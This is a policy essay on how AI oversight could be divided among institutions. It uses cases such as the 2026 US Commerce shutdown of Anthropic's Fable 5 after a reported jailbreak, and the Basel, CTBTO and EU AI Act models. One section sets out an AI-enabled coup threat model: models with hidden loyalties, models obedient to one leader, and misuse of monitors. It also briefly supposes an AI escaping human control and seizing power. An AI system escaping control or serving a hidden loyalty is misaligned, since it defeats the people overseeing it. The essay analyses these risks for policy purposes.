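This is evidence that splitting up surveillance doesn't prevent abuse, but it doesn't show that fragmented systems are as dangerous as central ones. Sania and colleagues chose six cases for which public information existed, and only one of them was highly fragmented. They looked for features that help authoritarian practices, not features that hinder them, which they left for later work. The harms also varied greatly in severity, from vague search reasons in America to mass detention in Xinjiang.

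The number-plate network is also a poor model of divided oversight. It has many owners, but an officer with access can search the shared data without the other owners' permission. It is closer to one large database with thousands of users than to several bodies that check each other. An AI monitor with ten regional offices would have the same defect if each office could search everyone's conversations.

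Amsterdam's software for spotting welfare fraud is the only one of the six systems that its operators have formally shut down. During testing, its developers found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens. City officials dropped it after a series of bias audits. Outside evaluators of the British police's facial recognition vans criticised how much discretion officers had, but the police have kept expanding the vans' use.

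## What happens when one government office can shut a model down?

The power to shut a model down can do harm the same day it is used, whereas most of the harm from surveillance builds up slowly, as officials keep information and search it later. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department's intervention took a commercial AI model away from users everywhere, the first time an American agency had done so.

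Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of trusted partners but offered Fable to the public because it had much stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

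### From a phone call to a shutdown

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials on Thursday 11 June about a jailbreak his researchers had found in Fable. He mentioned it during a conversation about something else, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its own AI models. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning.

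Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without describing it. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

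The rule about foreigners was in practice an order to shut the models down. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### Which danger was the order meant to stop?

Officials gave differing reasons afterwards, often anonymously. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said the government also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

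Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, note that the NSA had wanted emergency controls even before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

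These explanations call for different remedies, either improving Fable's safeguard or removing an untrustworthy organisation's access to Mythos, and neither would solve the other problem. Without a written reason, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the order fitted the danger.

Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from OpenAI, could produce the same results as the jailbreak. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. Both claims could be true, since Mythos might be uniquely dangerous even if this jailbreak exposed nothing unusual.

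### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he cited:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
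- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. It is also unclear whether anything was exported, because people who use Fable send a prompt and get an answer while the model stays on the company's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce published opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

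Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a conversation with a model as a release of the model's technology. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to use controlled items, which might cover some answers about cyberattacks. But that reading would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

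No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future Commerce Secretary could therefore use the same legal theory, and a company that sued could lose weeks of business before winning its case.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

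### Where were the government's experts?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said the law did not require them to review this kind of letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said Commerce had evaluated the risks. When a member asked who had evaluated them, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main model-testing office.

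Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives CAISI a much smaller role in the shutdown. The office seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing, but its findings apparently had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

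The experts had more influence over the models' return. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes, so the company had to make more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old ones, it is harder to see why the government needed to act so suddenly. The public can't check this claim, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments that same month.

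CAISI has about $15 million this year, and Transformer puts its British counterpart's funding at almost six times as much. More money would let CAISI run more tests, but nobody in the federal government has to act on the results. In the Fable case, officials could stop the model without waiting for the experts, whose own office had no power to stop it.

### The conditions for coming back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable stayed offline. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

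He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The agreement was therefore broader than the original order, which had covered only two models. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power. These should improve the tests, but they leave the government's testers partly dependent on the company whose models they are testing.

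Anthropic's new filter also inconveniences users slightly. The company says the filter blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### How voluntary was the voluntary framework?

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a step. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The head of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using secret tests of their hacking abilities. The order also stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing,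 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Lutnick's letter does not legally contradict the disclaimer, which covers only powers that the section itself might seem to create. Another clause leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, and Lutnick relied on export law that Congress had passed years earlier. But a developer reading the order on 2 June would hardly have guessed that a licence requirement was ten days away.

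The shutdown also made the framework less voluntary. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without receiving an order like Anthropic's. OpenAI complained that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). A power to stop models can therefore affect companies that have never received an order, so a count of formal shutdowns would not capture its full effect.

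### An emergency brake or an unexplained veto?

The favourable reading is that the government reacted quickly to a serious warning and then lifted its controls. The shutdown came less than two days after Jassy's call, and the controls lasted 18 days. Commerce loosened them in stages as its experts approved the changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 million people each lost $3 worth of use, a total of $600 million. The shutdown would have been worth that loss if it removed a 1.2 percent chance of a $50 billion cyberattack. But if attackers could have got the same help from another model, the shutdown removed almost none of that risk. The disagreement about other models mattered so much for this reason, yet the government never published its evidence.

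Critics say one department used a veto without publishing a standard, making written findings or offering an appeal. The order ended only because Lutnick chose to reverse it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes public criteria for restricting a model and a written finding of broad and continuing harm, which would go to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence.

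Neither the expiry date nor the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would have made a difference here, because Lutnick lifted the controls before either deadline. Written findings and a quick hearing would have helped more, since Anthropic could have disputed the evidence while its models were still offline. It is less clear whether the Act would stop a Secretary from using export law on some other ground, such as access by a foreign army.

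The case is also poor evidence of how a central monitor would behave. Commerce did not receive information on every AI system, and the warning came from a rival company. A monitor with its own test results might have dismissed the jailbreak as minor or found something worse. The absence of a known attack also does not prove that the order was unnecessary, because the order may have prevented one.

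But the power to shut models down would remain even without a central monitor. One department already had that power, or acted as if it did, and some members of Congress want to put such a power into law. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents.

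### The Pentagon's blacklist

Some of the suspicion about Lutnick's order came from an older dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and wanted a contract allowing any lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

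The government, like any customer, can stop buying from a supplier it doesn't trust. Telling thousands of other companies to stop as well is much closer to a regulator's power, and Anthropic argued that the government was using that power as a punishment.

Hegseth issued two designations under different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. The California court temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and later called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

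The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought the department had ample support for its view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk.

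On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling conflicts with the California court's decision on the parallel designation and gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argued that the Secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.

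Nearly nine months after the first designation, the courts had not settled whether the Pentagon could do this. A model shutdown can begin and end in less than three weeks. Later rulings can still deter abuse, but a company that needs its product back this month will usually negotiate.

The dispute also made Lutnick's motives harder to judge. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. But Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company to restore access, which they would have had little reason to do if the whole government had wanted revenge. An AI monitor would face the same doubts whenever it restricted a company that had quarrelled with the president, even if the danger was real.

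### Who can fire the regulator?

If a president can choose and dismiss the officials who run a monitor, those officials can guess what would get them fired, so the president doesn't need to give them improper orders.

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had worked in the first Trump administration. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes the department as saying only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer says that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic. CyberScoop reports that Fall also left after a few months and that the head of the standards institute above CAISI took over temporarily. The government did not explain Fall's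 departure.

Presidents can also remove inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments. Inspectors general exposed the gifts at the Minerals Management Service and warned for years about security at the government's personnel office. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Interior Department.

A 2022 law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each inspector he dismissed, and he did neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because he could have sent the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. The law could delay a dismissal and make the president explain it, but it could not protect an inspector he was determined to remove.

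For 90 years, members of some federal commissions had stronger protection from being fired. A law allowed presidents to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1935. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Lower courts ordered that she be reinstated. The Supreme Court let Trump keep her out while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and in 2026 it ruled for him.

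Suppose an AI monitor has a five-member board, and one member's term ends each year. A new president who has to wait for vacancies needs two to three years to appoint a majority. A president who can fire members can remove the old majority in a day, although the Senate may take much longer to confirm replacements.

There is a democratic argument for letting presidents dismiss the head of the monitor. If the head shut down a useful system out of stubbornness, or went easy on a former employer, voters could hold the president responsible only if the president could replace that person. Someone nobody can dismiss might also be the worst person to hold the power to shut systems down.

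After *Slaughter*, Congress can't easily create an American monitor that is both independent of the president and able to shut models down. A monitor built like the Comptroller General's office could still observe and evaluate models, but it would have to leave shutdowns to officials whom the president can fire.

### Could a tyranny become permanent?

A president who leaves office after four or eight years can do only limited damage with a monitor. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered a much worse case, in which a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, never ends.

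The worst totalitarian governments of the 20th century killed tens of millions of people, but none stayed fully totalitarian for very long. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died because their successors did not want to rule the same way. Freer countries also gave people somewhere to flee to and showed them that life could be better.

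Caplan therefore worried about anything that could remove these ways out. Medicine that kept a dictator alive for centuries would delay the change of leader. Better surveillance could identify a reformer before he rose high enough to take over. Caplan thought a world government would be the most dangerous, because it would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer neighbours to embarrass it.

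Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5 percent. His estimate dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. He admitted that these numbers involved a lot of guesswork, but the gap between the last two shows that he considers having many governments the main protection.

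Surveillance plays a smaller part in his history than one might expect. Stalin's and Mao's systems were softened by leaders at the top, not brought down by popular revolts. A monitor that read everyone's conversations would mainly help a ruler who also feared rivals inside the government, as most dictators do.

### Which parts of an AI-enabled coup need a monitor?

A would-be dictator has always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can leak the plan. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could do their work and would not refuse if its makers had trained it to obey. The first three rows below cover the three main dangers they identify, and the last row covers what a new dictator would need to do next.

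| What the plotters need | Could they do it without a central monitor? | How they could use a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that obey one leader | Yes, if the leader controls a government or an AI company | Order it not to examine those systems |
| A secret loyalty hidden in AI systems that others trust | Yes, if they can interfere with training | Have it certify the systems as safe |
| Powerful AI that nobody else has | Yes, if their lab is far enough ahead | Shut down rival models |
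| A way to find opponents | Yes, with existing police and spy agencies | Search people's conversations with AI |

A coup does not strictly require a central monitor, but a monitor that can shut models down could make it much easier for plotters to get exclusive access to powerful AI. They would not have to outdo every rival lab if they could turn off its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding which organisations could use Mythos. Nothing suggests that anyone was planning a coup, but a plotter would want that kind of control over access. Requiring two independent bodies to agree to a shutdown would make the power harder to misuse.

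A monitor that can only examine models is much less useful to plotters, and could be a serious obstacle to them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to have their models checked for secret loyalties, and want several groups to have access to the most powerful systems. Somebody outside the company must do the checks, and a monitor is an obvious candidate. Mehta's warning that a hostile government could inherit a coordinator applies here too, because plotters who controlled the examiners could ensure that nobody found anything.

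The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity, which is a serious gap here because its verifiers would have little reason to examine AI soldiers or AI officials that obeyed only the president. They would be better placed to catch a chief executive who had trained models to be loyal to him.

Uncontrolled AI could also produce a tyranny. If no outsider looked at the models, that company chief would have a much better chance of seizing power. An AI system that escaped human control might take power for itself. And after an AI disaster that killed thousands, frightened voters might accept emergency powers they would have rejected a month earlier, and a government might keep them permanently. People who oppose a monitor for fear of tyranny therefore also have to consider the tyrannies it might prevent.

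Caplan's guesses allow a rough comparison between the risk of tyranny a worldwide monitor would add and the AI risk it is meant to reduce. If creating the monitor raised the chance of a single world government by 4 percentage points, then on his numbers it would add about 1 point to the chance of a lasting tyranny. To be worth having, the monitor would have to reduce the chance of equally terrible AI outcomes by more than 1 point.

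A national monitor should do better on this count, because it leaves other governments outside its control. People could still flee abroad, and foreign laboratories could still build models banned at home. That protection would be much weaker if the country with the monitor also had AI far more powerful than anyone else's, since its rulers might be able to dominate other countries without forming a world government.

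## How can oversight be divided among several institutions?

Most proposals for dividing AI oversight resemble one of four designs, and each design has a precedent in AI or in an older field such as banking or nuclear weapons. The designs split different powers, so each reduces some failures and adds others.

| Design | Who sees | Who judges | Who can stop a system | Failure it reduces | Failure it adds |
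|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data, separate judgement | Every member | Each member for itself | Each member, on its own territory | One captured or mistaken judge deciding for everyone | More places to steal the data from |
| Common standards, national supervisors | Each supervisor, for its own companies | Each supervisor, by shared rules | Each supervisor, in its own market | Abuse by one government reaching every market | Uneven enforcement |
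| Licensed private regulators | The regulator a company hires | The same regulator | Usually nobody directly | Political control and underfunding | Regulators competing to be lenient |
| Overlapping governments | Several governments at once | Each of them | Depends on each government's law | One weak or captured government | Duplicate or conflicting demands |

### Sharing the data but not the verdict

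The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The organisation that monitors it, the CTBTO, has 307 certified facilities around the world. Most of them listen for waves travelling through the ground, the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gas. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes what happens after a suspicious event:

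1. The stations send their readings to Vienna with digital signatures, which would reveal any tampering on the way.
2. Computers work out which signals came from the same event. Every member state gets a list of events after one hour, and fuller lists after four and six hours.
3. Analysts check the lists and issue a corrected bulletin within two days.
4. Radioactive material may arrive later. Only this can reliably show that an explosion was nuclear, but the wind can take days or weeks to carry it to a station.
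5. Each government decides for itself what happened.

The CTBTO's member states can get its raw readings as well as its analysis, so a government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can redo their work. The CTBTO gives software and training to countries that lack the experts to do this, but a country that still can't analyse the data has to trust somebody else's conclusion.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO (2026). Smaller explosions are harder to identify, and one possible case is publicly disputed. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February a senior American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless.

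The network had recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. But it can identify only nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and CTBTO (2026) said these tremors were far too small for it to assess their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also detected a signal but could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

China's ambassador in Vienna defended his country by saying that the CTBTO had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That doesn't prove China held no test, because the network might not recognise a small one. The American official also alleged that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang cites a 2012 scientific report which found that a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a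 400-tonne test might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

Neither the United States nor China could make the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) endorse its version of events, and outsiders could compare both versions with the same readings. But nobody could settle the dispute. The treaty allows further checks in such cases only once it enters into force, and nine countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

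An AI monitoring system modeled on the nuclear test-ban network would send the same computing records and incident reports to several governments, so a captured analyst in one capital could not bury a worrying report. But a seismometer detects an explosion whether or not the country responsible cooperates, while an AI incident report exists only if a company writes one. Sharing AI reports is also riskier, because a description of a working jailbreak could be used in an attack, while earthquake readings are fairly safe to share with a rival. If 20 governments received the description and each had a 3 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 46 percent. Sharing everything therefore makes more sense for computing records than for the details of an attack.

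### One rulebook and many supervisors

Banking regulators share standards but keep most of their data in their own countries. Since the 1970s, central banks and supervisors have met as a committee in Basel, Switzerland, to agree on minimum rules for large international banks. One rule requires a bank's best-quality capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to equal at least 4.5 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. The committee has no legal power over any bank, so each country writes the rules into its own law, and its own supervisors inspect the banks and close them if necessary.

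Under the Basel banking rules, no foreign official can shut down a country's banks, but a country can leave out parts of the rules. In 2019 American regulators exempted banks like Silicon Valley Bank from the rule on holding enough easily sold assets, and four years later Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in a run.

Countries and banks can apply the same rule differently. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their risk estimates differed so much that, in the most extreme cases, a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent could have reported one as low as 8 percent or as high as 12 percent.

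The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision relies mainly on public embarrassment to get its members to follow its standards. It reviews each member's rules and publishes a grade, and in 2014 it graded the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant". A similar review of AI supervisors would be useful but harder to carry out, because there is not yet an agreed measure of a model's danger comparable to a bank's capital ratio.

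The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises only the general-purpose models, and authorities in the 27 member states, which supervise most of the systems that companies build with those models. The Commission's new powers over the models include fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

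On 27 July 2026, a few days before those powers began in August, an amending law moved some of the national authorities' work to the EU's AI Office in Brussels. Under that law, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model it runs on. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, while the Spanish authorities would supervise a recruitment tool that a Spanish start-up built on one of those models. Cooley, a law firm, notes that national authorities still take the lead in policing, border control, the courts and finance.

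The preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that the Act was changed partly because countries had been late in setting up their parts of the system, which made it harder for companies to comply. It also warns against overlaps and "divergent enforcement". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. The deadline had been the previous August.

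Centralising oversight in the EU's AI Office saves a company from dealing with 27 interpretations of one law. But if the AI Office misjudges a popular chatbot, a national authority has much less room to reach a different verdict. The EU gave up that backup, although in many countries the national authorities had barely started work.

The AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its powers to demand information are also useful only if it knows what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on the models and whistleblowers, which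 should give it some sources besides the developers.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of AI, and without American cooperation the body would have little access to most of the leading developers.

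### Private regulators with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have private organisations do most of the judging that governments do in the first two designs. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that a government should decide what results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) adds that the government would require every AI company to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulator could then set requirements and collect fines.

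A government might require that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to get bomb-making instructions from a model succeed. One private regulator might test for this with human attackers, while another might build software that attacks the model continuously. A company could switch to whichever regulator was cheaper or less disruptive, but every regulator would have to meet the government's target.

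*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a public commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that passed could not be sued for harm caused by people misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still be sued for harm from its own use of a model, such as when an agent escaped during an internal test.

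Ball's first argument against a central regulator is that it could be captured. He worries more about groups whose income he expects AI to threaten than about AI companies. These groups include lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, which are among the strongest lobbies in America. A single regulator would give them all one place to apply pressure. They might persuade it, for instance, to require a licensed professional to check any AI answer that competes with professional work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, because they require choosing between interests, and a technical agency has no special skill at that.

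Ball's other objections are practical. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he doubts that anyone can supervise advanced AI without using it. Congress underfunds even agencies whose work both parties support. His example is the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later involved in the Fable shutdown, which he says is short of money and relies on outdated computers. Labs also need to exchange safety information through someone they trust, since sharing it directly could break competition law. They might tell a neutral private body things they would hide from an agency with the power to punish them.

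These are good reasons to expect a central regulator to disappoint, but weaker reasons to expect private regulators to do better, because a lobby that can pressure a public agency can also pressure the commission that licenses the private bodies. Ball tries to limit this risk by restricting the commission to granting and revoking licences and investigating misconduct, with no broad authority to write rules.

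The best-known objection comes from the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. More competition doesn't seem to help, either. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, won business from the two market leaders, the leaders' corporate bond ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

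Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators compete on everything except quality, which the government would control through licences and targets. A licence alone is not enough, because the American government had officially recognised the big rating agencies too. The targets matter more, and they work best for harms that happen often. Suppose the companies under a strict regulator have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax regulator have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90 percent chance, so the government could hardly tell them apart before a disaster. It would have to measure something more common, such as successful jailbreaks, and hope that this predicts catastrophes.

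Ball's proposal includes a shared punishment that is meant to discourage leniency. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a body with a reputation for being lax.

Whether the threat of revoking a lenient body's licence deters labs from choosing it depends on how much they stand to gain and lose. Suppose a lenient body saves a lab $20 million a year, and losing the legal protection would cost the lab $500 million. The lab still benefits financially from choosing the lenient body unless that choice raises the yearly chance of losing the protection by more than 4 percentage points. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If one body had certified three of the five largest labs, revoking its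 licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits on the same day.

A government could instead assign private regulators to companies at random, an approach that helped make auditors honest in Gujarat. But companies could then no longer reward a regulator for finding a quicker or cheaper test, and the main reason to have a market is the hope that it will produce better methods.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that lawsuits come after the damage and that private regulators under such a scheme could not stop a reckless release. A developer that expects its next model to transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit several years later. Leicht was writing about SB 813, a California bill based on the same idea as Ball's proposal. A legislative committee put the bill on hold in 2025. He would accept private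 regulation if the government also built its own expertise, since only the government can step in during an emergency.

### Several governments at once

In the United States, states have begun to regulate frontier AI developers while Congress debates whether to do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

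New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

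A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will have to follow all three states' laws. If it discovers a serious incident on a Monday, New York should receive a report by Thursday, even if California doesn't receive one until two weeks later. A weak or distracted office in one state then matters less. But every report depends on the same employees noticing the problem, and if they miss it, no state receives a report. The Illinois audits may therefore add more safety than another reporting deadline would, because an outside auditor might find something the company had overlooked.

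Many companies and the Trump administration want federal law to override these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order alone cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. By November 2026 New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers.

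Supporters of federal pre-emption fairly object that the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislature, because developers usually build one model for the whole country. A small state is also unlikely to find enough people who can test a frontier model.

The case for keeping the state laws is stronger on safety grounds than on efficiency grounds. A president can dismiss the head of a federal monitor, but not California's attorney general. If the federal monitor was lenient with a friendly company, the states might be the only governments in the country still questioning it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues more broadly that AI governance should borrow the separation of powers and federalism from constitutional law, so that no single authority controls it.

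Congress could set a minimum that every developer must meet and let states add to it. It could also require all states to accept the same incident form, which would eliminate much of the duplicated paperwork while keeping every regulator in place.

### Monitoring without official access

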